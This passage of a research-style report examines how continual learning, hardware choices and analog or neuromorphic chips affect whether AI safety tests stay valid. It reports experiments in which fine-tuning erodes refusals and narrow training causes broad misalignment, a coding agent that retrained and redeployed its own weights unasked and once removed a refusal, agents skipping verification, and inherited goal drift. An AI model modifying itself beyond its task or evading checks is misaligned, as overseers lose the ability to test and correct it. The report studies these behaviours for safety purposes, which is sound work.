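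In one test of forgetting, models learned to translate Manchu and Kalamang, two languages with few speakers, from material in their context. An ordinary model did much worse when it learned one language after the other than when it learned each separately. A version of Hope with three extra levels of memory learned them one after the other and almost matched the ordinary model's separate results.

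Hope is worse at keeping exact details. The team also trained models from scratch and tested whether they could retrieve a long random identifier hidden in a text. This table shows how often each model succeeded.

| Model | Text of about 4,000 tokens | Text of about 16,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 78.0% | 40.8% |
| Hope without attention | 73.2% | 24.8% |
| Hope with attention | 76.8% | 42.4% |

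These tests cover memory within a single text, which is much easier than remembering months of work.

*Language Models Need Sleep* (2026) adds a phase to Nested Learning that makes new knowledge last. During "sleep", the model learns to reproduce the outputs of a smaller version of itself, in which some weights are switched off. This process, a form of distillation, moves knowledge from fast blocks to slow ones. A second stage, called dreaming, is meant to let the model improve itself. The paper reports good results on learning facts and on continual learning, but distillation may not suit every kind of new knowledge. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) finds that distillation methods accumulate knowledge stably but struggle to replace outdated facts. Reinforcement learning during use replaces them best but is sensitive to unreliable rewards, which a system learning from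 customers' ratings would often receive.

### Why a safety test would expire

A developer who tests a current model for deception learns something about millions of conversations, because the same weights produce them all. If each copy kept learning in the workplace where it was used, the copies would soon differ from the tested model and from each other.

Suppose each update had a 0.1% chance of causing a serious change in conduct, independently of the others. A copy that updated daily would have a

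1 − 0.999³⁶⁵ ≈ 31%

chance of such a change within a year. If 1,000 copies each made just one update, the chance that at least one of them changed would be 63%. The 0.1% is invented, but fine-tuning experiments show that some training data is far more dangerous than that.

Further training can weaken a model's safety training, even when the new data is harmless. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Xiangyu Qi and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama 2 chat model with 7 billion weights on an ordinary collection of instructions and answers. Its rate of seriously harmful answers to harmful requests rose from 0.3% to about 16%.

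Narrow training can also change conduct in unrelated areas. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with undisclosed security flaws. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers, such as that AI should enslave people, about 20% of the time. The original model gave none. The effect disappeared when the users in the training examples asked for flawed code for a security class, so the model was probably learning something about the intentions behind the code. Narrow training doesn't always have such broad effects. Yudelson and Ivanov's models learned to cheat without becoming worse in most other ways.

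Some agents may retrain themselves even if their developers don't intend it. *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems*, a September 2026 report from the AI security company Irregular, describes a coding agent that had to fix an application giving wrong answers. The same model powered both the agent and the application. Nobody told the agent to train anything, but it had access to the weights and training tools, and it fine-tuned the model and installed the new version. Every later copy of the agent ran on the changed weights. Agents were less likely to propose this when the application itself had a clear fix, and they didn't always complete the update. In another experiment, an agent's retraining removed a refusal that the model had learned.

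These experiments only approximate learning after release. Qi's and Betley's teams chose the data and trained on it in one concentrated block. A deployed system would learn from a mixture of tasks and from people's corrections, which could make any shift smaller. But it would also help create its own training data. If it skipped a safety check and nothing went wrong, the reward for finishing quickly would make it more likely to skip the next one.

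Mirtaheri and colleagues studied something closer to real learning on the job, and found this kind of change without updating the weights. Agents that kept past attempts in their context looked up less information, as we would hope, but they often failed to inspect the current task or verify their work. In this case, adding GRPO, which updates the weights, helped restore these habits. But the rewards came from reliable automatic graders, which many workplaces don't have.

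### DeepMind's judgement on goal drift

In their 2025 safety plan, Shah and colleagues considered a deeper change. A model that reasoned powerfully enough during use might improve the concepts through which it understands the world, and its goals might then change because they depended on the old concepts. Philosophers and AI researchers call this an ontological crisis. For example, a doctor who aims to keep patients' four humours in balance has to decide what that aim means after learning modern medicine. Shah and colleagues accepted that learning in context could change a model's tendencies so much that safety training no longer applied.

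They nevertheless left goal drift out of their plan, because in-context learning looked much too weak to cause it. They cited an earlier prediction that AI would lag behind people for a long time at learning how to learn. They also cited ARC-AGI, a series of tests of this skill designed to be easy for people and hard for AI, and the limit on step-by-step computation inside a transformer.

The evidence from ARC-AGI has since reversed. OpenAI's o3 scored 3% on the second version of the test in May 2025, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8% in November 2026. In the third version, systems must work out the rules of unfamiliar environments by acting in them. Leading models scored below 1% when it appeared in March 2026. By November, according to ARC Prize, which runs the tests, Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on one adapted to OpenAI's models. The limit on computation inside a transformer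 still exists, but models can partly get around it by writing out their reasoning.

These scores don't show that goal drift is happening, because a model can work out the rules of a game without rebuilding the concepts behind its goals. But they do make goal drift more plausible, which removes much of the reason for setting it aside. Shah and colleagues recommended monitoring this ability so that people would notice such a change.

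Direct tests of goal drift have mostly used goals written in the prompt. *Technical Report* (2025) reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet drifted very little over more than 100,000 tokens, though the test environment was too simple to reliably measure how susceptible such a model is. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) put newer models in charge of a simulated hedge fund and told them to maximise profit. The models mostly kept to this goal under pressure, but when they continued from a record in which a weaker agent had already drifted, they often drifted too. A similar experiment in a simulated emergency room suggested that the effect depends heavily on the setting. An agent that relies on notes from earlier agents could therefore inherit their mistakes about what it should be doing, even if its own weights stay the same.

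### Byrnes's case against learning to learn by imitation

Steven Byrnes, who also argues that present models get nearly all their ability from imitation, thinks notes and longer contexts can never amount to what he calls real continual learning. He means building new ways of thinking on top of earlier ones, as a person does over a 20-year career, and a 15-year-old could not skip those years by reading any set of notes.

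In *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* (2026), Byrnes imagines training a transformer to imitate another network as that network learns an Atari game over a million steps. The transformer could learn to play as well as the network it watched. But Byrnes expects that once its weights were frozen, it couldn't keep improving for another ten million moves as the original would. It would have to reproduce in its temporary activity what the other network does by changing its weights millions of times. The only practical way to find out where those changes lead is to make them, and a system that makes them is running a learning algorithm of its own rather than imitating one.

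In another thought experiment, Byrnes removes all linear algebra from a language model's training data and then puts a textbook on the subject in its context. He predicts that the model couldn't build on the subject, though nobody has run the experiment. To understand eigenvectors, the model would first have to understand matrices and matrix multiplication, and it has only a limited number of layers to do this before writing each token. Writing notes wouldn't help, because the model would have to interpret them with the same weights.

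One critic replied that a model could write an explanation of matrices suited to how it reads. Its early layers could then turn the explanation into a usable concept, and later steps could build on that. Reward training could teach the model to write such explanations and notice when they fail. Byrnes thinks this only makes the textbook longer. The critic conceded that current models were bad at forming concepts this way, but thought they might not need to be very good at it to automate AI research, because much of the remaining work uses existing ideas.

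Others blamed the transformer rather than imitation, since a recurrent network's state could in principle do the job of changing weights. One commenter built a small recurrent network that imitated a simple learning algorithm for 50 steps and then kept learning to step 100. Byrnes accepts that a large enough state could work in principle but doubts that training would ever find such a solution at a useful scale. He also dismisses several papers that claim to have taught a network to learn by imitation. He thinks their networks learned good strategies from the teacher, much as someone can beat a video game quickly after watching a friend work out how. A better test would be to stop the demonstrations while the teacher is still improving and check whether the student goes on to surpass it.

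Byrnes supported his view with reports that language models fall back on familiar ideas when attempting very original work. He wrote in March 2026, before much of the year's progress in AI mathematics, so those reports are now weaker evidence. The argument about limited layers doesn't depend on them.

The dispute affects how much researchers can learn from present models. If the critics are right, a model with a long context and good notes is already an early continual learner, and researchers can study how its behavior changes with experience. If Byrnes is right, systems that truly learn on the job will need an algorithm that keeps changing their weights. Researchers could then use present models to learn about the starting point, but would learn much less about where years of learning might lead.

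### Keeping the evidence current

*Position* (2026), a paper in favour of continual reinforcement learning, disputes the idea that a fixed system is safer because people can test it thoroughly. As the world changes, a fixed system either gets worse or needs people to intervene, and both carry risks. This is a fair objection to relying on old tests, but it doesn't show that a system which changes itself will change for the better.

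Developers could repeat their tests after each update. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) trains 20 facts into a model one at a time and checks whether all the earlier ones remain usable. Developers could use the same design to check whether a model's refusals or honest answers persist. However, *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), a survey of robot models, considers exhaustive retesting impractical because the range of possible inputs is so large. It recommends smaller sets of tests along with monitoring during use.

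Limits on updates would make those smaller sets more informative. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) aims to lower the loss on new tasks while keeping

alignment drift ≤ δ

where drift measures how much safety has deteriorated and δ is the most that developers will tolerate. Measuring drift during training is expensive, so the method instead filters out examples likely to cause a disproportionate share of it. Mirtaheri and colleagues confined learning to a small set of add-on weights, which leaves the original model intact. A developer who found a problem could remove the add-on and return to the version that had passed its tests, at the cost of losing what the system had learned.

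Developers already need some of these precautions. A present model with six months of notes can behave differently from the same model with an empty context, so testing it without the notes may miss how it would behave with them. Weight updates make the problem harder because people can read notes and delete the bad ones, but can't easily find the part of an update that made a system careless. If a system updated its weights only while offline, developers could test the new weights before putting it back into use. But if it updated every few hundred tokens, the weights would change again before the tests were finished.

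## How does hardware decide which learning methods succeed?

A system that updated its weights after every experience would run inefficiently on the chips that AI companies own, because those chips work best when they process hundreds of examples at once. Several of the learning rules that perform worse than backpropagation also run inefficiently on these chips, so the hardware might partly explain their poor results.

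In *The Hardware Lottery*, the computer scientist Sara Hooker (2020) coined the term "hardware lottery" for cases in which a research idea succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives.

### Ideas that had to wait

Hooker's main example is deep learning. Researchers had backpropagation by the 1960s and reinvented it twice. They had deep convolutional networks by 1982 and combined the two in 1989, but most of the field didn't accept deep networks as promising until decades later.

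Hooker blames much of the delay on the central processing unit (CPU), the general-purpose chip in an ordinary computer. A CPU is good at complicated sequences of instructions, but it gets its data from memory through a narrow channel. A neural network mostly multiplies matrices, which involves a huge number of simple operations that could run in parallel. Engineers built parallel machines in the 1980s but designed most of them for programs that reason with logical rules. Later chips for neural networks had too few buyers to pay for repeated redesigns.

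Deep learning lacked suitable hardware until researchers began training networks on graphics processing units (GPUs) in the 2000s. GPUs were developed for video games, and they draw pictures by performing many simple operations in parallel. In 2012 Google used 16,000 CPU cores to train a network that recognised cats. A year later, another team did the same task with two CPU cores and four GPUs. Better chips in 1990 might not have been enough, because deep learning also lacked data, and ImageNet appeared only in 2009.

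Capsule networks are a more recent case, though nobody knows whether they would have succeeded on other hardware. An ordinary unit outputs one number, whereas a capsule outputs a small group of numbers that can describe, for example, how an object is tilted. The designers hoped this would help networks recognise objects from new angles. Barham and Isard (2019), in *Machine learning systems are stuck in a rut*, found that capsules ran reasonably well on CPUs but caused trouble on GPUs and on Google's AI chips, called TPUs. The software for these chips relies on a small set of heavily tuned routines, and capsules didn't match any of them. The best workaround was to fit capsules into the existing routines, which required copying and rearranging about 100 times more data than the calculation needed.

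In *How to Accelerate Capsule Convolutions in Capsule Networks*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2021) identified the mismatch between capsule convolutions and GPUs. An ordinary convolution amounts to one big matrix multiplication, while a capsule convolution needs many small ones. They reorganised the small ones so that a GPU could do them in parallel, which cut the time for one forward and backward pass through a five-layer network from 2,220 to 510 milliseconds. The chip was the same, so much of the speed disadvantage came from software. They didn't compare the result with an ordinary network, so we can't tell how much of the disadvantage remained, and the faster capsule network might still have been worse at its task.

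### Operations per byte

Some calculations suit a GPU better than others mainly because the chip can do arithmetic much faster than it can fetch numbers. Engineers describe a calculation by its arithmetic intensity, the number of operations it performs per byte it moves to or from memory.

Take a layer whose weight matrix has m rows and m columns, and give it a batch of b inputs. Each input takes one multiplication and one addition per weight, or 2bm² operations in total. In 16-bit format every number occupies two bytes, so the chip moves 2m² bytes of weights and 4bm bytes of inputs and outputs:

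intensity = 2bm² / (2m² + 4bm) = bm / (m + 2b)

When m is much larger than b, this is roughly b, because the weights make up most of the traffic and the chip reads them only once, however many inputs use them.

Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, can do about 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations a second but move only 3.35 trillion bytes. Sarkar and colleagues calculate that it therefore has to do about 300 operations per byte to keep its arithmetic units busy. When the chip multiplies a single input by a matrix of weights, those units do useful work about 0.3% of the time. If the matrix has 8,192 rows and columns, the chip has to process at least 324 inputs together to keep the units busy. In *Computational Challenges on the Road to AGI*, Hennessy (2026) notes that running more tasks in parallel can hide the delay before data arrives, but not a shortage of bandwidth, the amount of data that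 can arrive each second.

Nvidia's newer Rubin chip needs slightly fewer operations per byte to be fully used in 16-bit format. The specifications published by the technology site Wccftech list 4,000 trillion operations and 22 trillion bytes a second, or about 180 operations per byte. But Nvidia promotes the chip mainly for 4-bit numbers, and Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD* lists 50,000 trillion operations a second for running models in that format, or about 2,300 per byte. Since a 4-bit weight takes up half a byte, each input contributes about four operations per byte, and the chip needs a batch of roughly 570 inputs to be fully used.

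This arithmetic helps explain the transformer's success. During training, a transformer processes all the tokens of a text at once, so a text of 1,000 tokens supplies a batch of 1,000. An older recurrent network processes tokens one at a time, so the same text supplies a batch of one. *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) describes how a design that trains efficiently on existing hardware tends to attract better tools, larger experiments and more money, until its dominance looks theoretically inevitable.

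### A hundredfold difference on the same chip

Evolution strategies show how much this matters for a learning rule. In the ordinary version, each altered copy of the model has its own full set of weights. With b copies, the chip does 2bm² operations but also has to read 2bm² bytes of weights. The b cancels out:

intensity = m / (m + 2)

This ratio of operations to bytes is always below 1, and adding copies doesn't raise it. EGGROLL avoids the problem because its copies share one large matrix and differ only by a pair of thin ones, which take little memory. The table shows the operations per byte that Sarkar and colleagues' formulas give for a layer with 8,192 rows and columns, when each thin matrix is one column wide. An H100 needs about 300 operations per byte to use its full computing speed.

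| Inputs or altered copies at once | One unaltered model | Ordinary evolution strategies | EGGROLL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 32 | 32 | 1 | 32 |
| 352 | 324 | 1 | 300 |
| 1,024 | 819 | 1 | 683 |

EGGROLL's noise adds about 0.03% to the arithmetic. In a speed test on one GPU, with the noise prepared in advance, EGGROLL ran at up to 91% of the speed of an unaltered model and about a hundred times faster than ordinary evolution strategies. On the same budget, a lab using ordinary evolution strategies could have run only about a hundredth as many trials, and might reasonably have concluded that evolution can't train large models.

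Before EGGROLL, researchers could keep the chip busy by making fewer copies of the model and giving each one hundreds of questions. Hoy and colleagues' formula links small populations of copies to forgetting, so some of the forgetting that looks like a property of the learning rule may be a side effect of the chip.

EGGROLL's designers paired their new learning rule with a different number format and architecture, which they also fitted to the hardware. They gave their language model 8-bit integer weights partly because the H100 multiplies those fastest. They replaced a standard rescaling step that needs square roots, which are slow to compute with integers. For fine-tuning, they chose recurrent models, because a transformer has to store a record of earlier tokens for every copy of the model, which takes up memory that could hold more copies.

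### Why sparse and asynchronous rules do worse

Local learning rules can run efficiently on GPUs if their updates are batched, though people often assume that being local makes them slow. If a program applies a Hebbian rule after every example, it does two operations per weight and moves four bytes, two to read the old value and two to write the new one. Its intensity, the number of operations per byte moved, is therefore 0.5. JAX's *All About Rooflines*, a guide to AI chips, gives the same figure for a dot product, which multiplies two lists of numbers pair by pair and adds up the results. Even the slower of the two arithmetic units on one of Google's TPUs needs an intensity of about 3 to stay busy. If the program instead adds up the changes from b examples and applies them together, the intensity rises to about b/2, so a large batch keeps the chip busy.

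A sparse rule, under which only a few units are active at a time, may save little time on a GPU. Suppose each example activates a random 1% of a layer's inputs. The program could skip 99% of the arithmetic, but in a batch of 300, about 95% of the units are active for at least one example (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). The chip still has to read nearly all the weights, so on an H100 the batch takes almost as long as if every unit had been active. GPUs also do arithmetic in fixed blocks, which makes scattered zeros hard to skip.

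Asynchronous rules, which can change a weight whenever a pulse arrives, cannot process examples in batches because the weights may change between one example and the next. Al Mubasher and Awad conclude that rules that are both sparse and asynchronous typically make poor use of mainstream chips, and treat this as a case of the hardware lottery. Brain-like chips, which keep weights close to the units that use them, could avoid much of this inefficiency.

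### The software lottery

Programming tools can favour an idea in the same way. From the 1960s to the mid-1980s, most AI research was symbolic, building systems out of explicit facts and if-then rules. This approach stayed popular partly because it was convenient to program in the main AI languages, LISP and Prolog, which were designed for it. Writing a neural network in them was awkward, so most people who wanted one used lower-level languages such as C++. Hooker finds no clearly suitable language for neural networks until Matlab in 1992, and a better set of tools only in the 2000s.

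In language modelling, attention now has the advantage. Yazdanbakhsh (2025), in *Beyond Moore's Law*, gives the example of FlashAttention, a program that arranges attention's calculations to suit how GPUs and TPUs use memory. Anyone who proposes a replacement for attention has to compare its first implementation with versions of attention that have been tuned this way for years. Barham and Isard describe a "performance cliff" for calculations that nobody has yet identified as important.

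When software holds back a learning method, fixing it is much cheaper than developing new hardware. Small teams sped up both capsules and evolution strategies by rewriting programs for existing chips. Hooker estimated in 2020 that a new generation of chip takes two to three years and $30 million to $80 million to develop.

### Do chips follow the algorithms?

Successful methods also influence hardware, because companies design chips to suit them. Google built its TPU for neural networks, and Yazdanbakhsh reports that it performed 30 to 80 times as many operations per watt as other processors when running them. More recently, the leading language models moved to mixture-of-experts designs, which use only a few parts of the network to process each token. Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia designed the six types of chip in its Rubin systems together, with 72 GPUs in each rack. Nvidia says these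 systems can train mixture-of-experts models with a quarter of the GPUs its previous generation needed.

Hardware and learning methods therefore influence each other, but this doesn't help an idea that has yet to succeed. A chip is economically viable only if people will use it for more than three years, so Hooker argues that designers optimise for older models with proven commercial uses. Mixture-of-experts models were a low-risk choice because they still consist largely of matrix multiplications. Chips designed around successful models make those models even cheaper, which makes it harder for other methods to compete.

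Recent chips leave somewhat more room for different learning methods, though so far they mostly help methods close to present ones. *Hardware Acceleration for Neural Networks* (2025), a survey, finds that engineers still design accelerators around multiplying full matrices, but increasingly add support for sparsity and for mixing number formats. Hooker expected this in 2020, when removing individual weights from a network did little to speed it up on existing chips. *AI+HW 2035* (2026) sets a ten-year goal of chips that people can adapt to new kinds of model without redesigning the silicon.

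The best design depends on the chip, even among similar architectures. *Hardware Co-Design Scaling Laws via Roofline Modelling for On-Device LLMs* (2026) describes a search through 1,942 architectures for language models that run on a user's own device. The best designs for different hardware limits differed especially in how much of a mixture-of-experts network was active at once. This is some of the most direct evidence for Hooker's thesis, although the candidates were all language models and differed only modestly.

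### How much can we blame on the chips?

The hardware lottery thesis is hard to test because nobody trained the losing ideas at full scale, so a supporter of any failed method can blame the chips. Hooker concedes that it is difficult to know whether an idea would have succeeded on different hardware, and *The Giant Hippocampus* adds that the lottery doesn't prove the alternatives were better.

To judge whether hardware held a method back, it can help to ask whether the method does worse after the same amount of learning or only after the same amount of time. Forward-forward mostly does worse after the same amount of learning. Wu and colleagues traced its low accuracy to the way it trains each layer, so a faster chip would have shortened training without making the network more accurate. Equilibrium propagation is a better candidate for a method held back by hardware, because it nearly matched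 backpropagation on ImageNet but runs slowly on ordinary chips.

EGGROLL belongs partly in both groups. Better use of the chip made it much faster, but in pretraining it still needed far more processor time than backpropagation. Most of that extra time is probably due to the method itself, since each trial returns only one score.

This comparison is still a little unfair to the alternatives. Researchers have spent decades finding network designs, starting weights and step sizes that suit backpropagation, and other methods usually have to use the same ones.

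Hardware's selection of learning methods isn't entirely arbitrary. On any chip that separates memory from arithmetic, moving data takes time and energy, so methods that reuse each number many times have an advantage. A different history of digital chips might therefore have favoured similar methods. The advantage would be much smaller on hardware that computes where it stores the weights.

The best learning method can also depend on ordinary hardware, such as the links between computers. Suppose computers joined by slow links had to train a model with a billion weights. With backpropagation, each computer would normally have to send a slope for every weight at every update, or about 2 gigabytes in 16-bit format. Using evolution strategies, Sarkar and colleagues pack the results of ten trials into one byte, so a million trials produce only about 105 kilobytes. Evolution strategies might therefore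 be the better choice if computing power were plentiful but communication were slow.

Present methods succeeded partly because they suit the available chips, so their success is good evidence of what works on GPUs and similar chips but much weaker evidence of what would work best on other hardware. Companies will want to use the chips they are buying now for several years, so the next leading systems will probably still rely on large batches and matrix multiplication, and findings that depend on those features should carry over. If the hardware did change, the learning rule, architecture and number format could all change with it, as they did on a small scale in EGGROLL. If an earlier finding then stopped holding, researchers would have few intermediate systems to show which change was responsible.

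## What would change if models ran on analog or brain-like chips?

Today's AI chips are digital, so a model is a file that people can copy, read and compare with other files, and they can pause the model while it runs. A digital chip treats any voltage close enough to the right level as an exact 0 or 1, so small voltage differences between chips don't affect the result. Kleiner (2024), in *Consciousness qua Mortal Computation*, adds that programs refer to a fixed list of operations, the instruction set, rather than to the circuits that carry them out. The same weights therefore behave nearly the same on any machine, with small differences because chips may add numbers in a different order and round them differently.

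Many safety experiments depend on having identical copies of a model. Højmark and colleagues trained two copies of o3 on opposite documents, and could attribute the difference in behaviour to the documents because the copies had started out identical. Some of the hardware that might replace digital chips would make such experiments impossible.

### Multiplying with currents

An analog in-memory chip stores each weight as the conductance of a tiny device, which is how easily current flows through it. The devices form a grid. The chip applies its inputs as voltages to the rows, each device passes a current equal to its conductance times its voltage, and the wires add up the currents in each column:

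current in a column = G₁V₁ + G₂V₂ + …

With conductances of 2 and 3 and voltages of 1 and 0.5, the current is 3.5. A grid with 512 rows and columns does 262,144 multiplications this way in one step. The weights stay in the grid, so the chip avoids the memory traffic that keeps a GPU mostly idle when it handles one input at a time. *Enabling Retraining-Free Accurate Inference in Analog Compute in Memory Accelerators* (Karfakis and Gupta, 2026) cites projections that such chips could be 40 to 140 times as energy-efficient as the A100, an older Nvidia GPU, for models that fit on the chip.

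The savings come with errors, because engineers can't set a conductance exactly and it drifts afterwards. Each column also needs an analog-to-digital converter (ADC) to turn its current back into a number. *Analog and hybrid computing in the 21st century* (2026) warns of an "ADC wall", where the converters use more energy and space than the calculation itself.

### Spikes, light and heat

Neuromorphic chips imitate the brain's use of brief pulses. Each unit has a voltage V that leaks away over time and rises with input. A simplified version of the equation that Al Mubasher and Awad give is

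V ← 0.9V + input; if V reaches 1, send a pulse and reset V to 0

With a steady input of 0.3, V rises to 0.3, 0.57, 0.81 and 1.03, so the unit sends a pulse on the fourth step. The chip does little work for units that receive nothing. If a fraction ρ of the activity is zero, an ideal chip runs 1/(1 − ρ) times as fast. In *Event-Driven Language Models with Sparse Neural Activity for Neuromorphic Hardware*, Richter, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained a language model with enough zeros in its activity to skip up to 76% of its operations, which would make an ideal chip about four times as fast.

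Photonic chips calculate with light. *Beyond Silicon* (2026) describes meshes in which beams split and recombine. The waves reinforce each other when they arrive in step and cancel when they arrive out of step, so a mesh with the right settings multiplies a list of inputs by a matrix.

Thermodynamic computers use the random motion that other chips try to suppress. *Energy-Time-Accuracy Tradeoffs in Thermodynamic Computing* (2026) defines them as hardware that goes through a random process in order to sample from a desired distribution. In one type, units called p-bits flip between 0 and 1, with odds that depend on their neighbours:

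P(bit = 1) = σ(sum of weight × neighbour's value)

A sum of 0 gives a 50% chance, and a sum of 2 gives an 88% chance. With suitable weights, the most frequent patterns are useful ones, such as pictures of digits. *Generative thermodynamic computing* (2025) proposes a continuous version that would turn noise into data much as a diffusion model does, but through the device's own physics.

### What researchers have built so far

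Analog chips have run small transformers. *Demonstration of transformer-based ALBERT model on a 14nm analog AI inference chip* (2025) describes a language model with 7.1 million distinct weights, stored in 28.3 million devices. Its average score on seven language tasks was 1.8% below the digital version's. Drift reduced accuracy by about 5% over 30 days, but recalibration cut the drop to under 1%. *An analog-AI chip for energy-efficient speech recognition and transcription* (2023) had used similar hardware to run a speech model with 45 million weights.

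Abreu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Neuromorphic Principles for Efficient Large Language Models on Intel Loihi 2*, adapted a language model with 370 million weights to Intel's neuromorphic chip. In tests on a GPU, the adapted model averaged 39.8% on six language tasks, compared with 41.1% for a similar transformer. They estimate that Loihi 2 would use 405 millijoules per token. Two other transformers used at least 719 on a small GPU, and the team's own model used about 9,800 on an H100. However, the H100 was generating one text at a time, and it would need about 300 millijoules per token if it could generate 32 at once with the same power and in the same time.

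Much larger neuromorphic machines exist. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) lists a Chinese one with over two billion units that draws about 2,000 watts, but we can't infer from the number of units how capable a model it can run. Brain-inspired models can also run on conventional chips. *SpikingBrain explained* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the largest tests of China's SpikingBrain language models used ordinary data-centre GPUs.

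Published figures for the energy photonic chips use per operation differ by a factor of several thousand. *Photonic convolutional neural network with pre-trained in situ training* (2026) estimates 36.5 picojoules for its design and calls this 220 to 330 times lower than the best Nvidia GPUs. That would mean a GPU uses at least 8,000 picojoules per operation, but *Training thermodynamic computers by gradient descent* (2025) gives about 1 picojoule as the usual figure for digital computing. *Integrated photonic neuromorphic computing* (2025) lists a far more efficient photonic chip, Taichi, at 160 trillion operations per joule, or about 0.006 picojoules each. Taichi sorted handwritten characters into 1,623 categories with 91.9% accuracy, but this is a much smaller task than language modelling.

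Thermodynamic computers have the largest projected energy savings but the least evidence behind them. *Training thermodynamic computers by gradient descent* estimates that such a device could recognise a digit with less than a ten-millionth of the energy a digital computer needs. *Thermalizing Stochastic Programs* (2026) cites simulations in which generating data takes between a ten-thousandth and a millionth of the energy a GPU needs, and its own demonstrations also run in software. *Stateless Stochastic Computing for Generative AI on Superconducting Logic* (2026) does report hardware demonstrations on several platforms, including ordinary digital circuits.

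### Moving a trained model onto a new chip

Developers first trained the language models in the analog and neuromorphic demonstrations on digital computers, using backpropagation. They still have the original model file, and the data, objective and learning rule are unchanged. By the dependency test, most findings should still hold if the chip computes nearly the same function.

That takes some work. Karfakis and Gupta simulated Phi-4, a language model with 14 billion weights, on an analog chip one day after programming. Its average score on four benchmarks fell from 74.4% to 27.0%, close to guessing. A few large weights had forced the chip to squeeze all the others into a narrow range, where small errors mattered more. The researchers spread these weights out with two rotations, R and S, that cancel in exact arithmetic:

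Wx = Rᵀ (R W Sᵀ) (S x)

The chip stores the part in the first brackets, and digital circuits do the rest. With this and a related correction, Phi-4's score recovered to 72.2%, and the extra steps added less than 1% to the model's operations. Anyone reading the conductances would find scrambled weights, but could unscramble them using the known rotations.

The usual alternative is to train the model further with simulated noise so that it learns to tolerate errors. Büchel, Chalas and colleagues (2025) did this with billions of tokens in *Analog Foundation Models*. This is riskier for safety than Karfakis and Gupta's method, because extra training can weaken a model's refusals even when the training data is harmless. Their method leaves the model's original function intact apart from the chip's errors.

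A model could get similar scores on two devices but answer different questions correctly. Xi, Ji and colleagues (2026) checked for this in *Cross-platform frequency-domain physical neural networks with identical models and parameters*, using the same 12,348 trained numbers in optical and electronic devices to sort pictures into four types of clothing and accessories. The optical device gave the same answer as a digital calculation on 497 of 500 pictures, and the electronic device did so on all 500. An earlier acoustic device was about as accurate with the same numbers.

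Developers would need a similar comparison for a language model's refusals and honesty. If the model gave a dangerous answer once in 10,000 prompts, that rate could rise tenfold without visibly changing a benchmark score. They would also have to test several chips. *Variance-Aware Noisy Training* (2025) explains that noise differs between chips and changes with temperature, and finds that a network trained for one level of noise loses accuracy at others. Rahman and Qian's *Attention Under Attack* reports that analog noise does the most harm in the calculations that feed attention, so findings about attention may be especially likely to fail on analog chips.

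### Mortal computation

Far fewer findings would carry over to a system that learned inside an analog device. Geoffrey Hinton called this possibility mortal computation in the 2022 forward-forward paper. As Kleiner quotes the paper, the learned weights are useful only on one piece of hardware, so the computation "dies with the hardware".

Hinton (2023), in *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, explains that digital computers need precise manufacturing and a lot of energy to make every chip behave alike. If we gave up that requirement, we could use very low-power analog chips and train the model on each chip to exploit that chip's quirks.

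The two-weight network shows why copying weights from one chip to another would fail. It should output 3 when its input is 1. Suppose chip A's devices multiply the weights by 0.8 and 1.1, and nobody has measured these factors. Training on chip A finds weights whose product is about 3.41, because 0.8 × 1.1 × 3.41 ≈ 3. On chip B, whose devices multiply the weights by 1.2 and 0.9, the same weights produce an output of about 3.68 instead of 3. An engineer who knew all four factors could correct for them, but measuring billions of devices could cost more than the cheap hardware saves.

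Ordinary backpropagation works poorly on analog chips because it calculates slopes from a model of how each part responds, and that model would be wrong. Hinton therefore wanted a learning rule that didn't need such a model. Tests of learning in analog devices are still small. *Making Analog Training Scale* (2026) simulates language models only 48 numbers wide that learn Shakespeare one character at a time, and it still computes the slopes for the weights digitally.

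Real systems can fall between the two cases. *High computational density nanophotonic media for machine learning inference* (2025) describes an optical chip that researchers designed by simulation. The finished chip was only 50.0% accurate at first, and compensating for its errors raised that to 86.7%. People can still inspect the original design file, even if each chip needs its own corrections.

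### Testing a system that nobody can copy

Without exact copies, researchers couldn't train one copy of a system to cheat and keep an identical one for comparison. They would have to compare groups of similar devices, as medical researchers compare groups of patients, and would need more devices to detect the same effect.

Interpreting a model would also be harder. Researchers might still read the chip's conductances, but they couldn't work out what it computes without also knowing that chip's physical quirks. Sparse autoencoders use a network's activity, so they could work wherever the chip converts that activity into digital numbers. But this conversion is a bottleneck, which gives designers a reason to do as little of it as possible. Even with good recordings, researchers would have to identify the features again in every device.

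Exact replay would be impossible too. When a digital model fails, an investigator can restore its state and random seed and get nearly the same run again. In a thermodynamic computer the randomness comes from heat, so the investigator couldn't reproduce it. Developers also couldn't reliably return a mortal system to a version that had passed its tests, as they can with a digital model by restoring an old file.

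Behavioural tests would still work, since they need only inputs and outputs, but each test would cover only one device. If 300 randomly chosen devices all passed, we could be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of devices made and trained in the same way would fail, because 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05. We could be less confident if the devices kept learning after the test.

Tying what a model learns to one particular chip would have some safety benefits. Nobody could steal the model by copying a file, and it couldn't spread by copying itself to other computers.

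Some arguments against consciousness in present AI would also give much less reason to deny it to a mortal successor, one whose computation is tied to its particular hardware. *AIs are not people* (Belrose, 2026) argues that AI can't be conscious, partly because people can copy and reset it. Kleiner argues that if consciousness is a computation, and some conscious animals can't run programs, then consciousness must be a mortal computation. Kleiner takes this as an initial reason to doubt that present AI is conscious.

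### Why Hinton came to favour digital systems

A mortal device's knowledge would be lost when the device failed unless another device had learned to imitate its outputs, which is a form of distillation. Hinton compares this to education and calls it "a slow and painful process". A finding about the first device's behavior would apply to the second only to the extent that the imitation was accurate, and the second might produce the same outputs in a different way.

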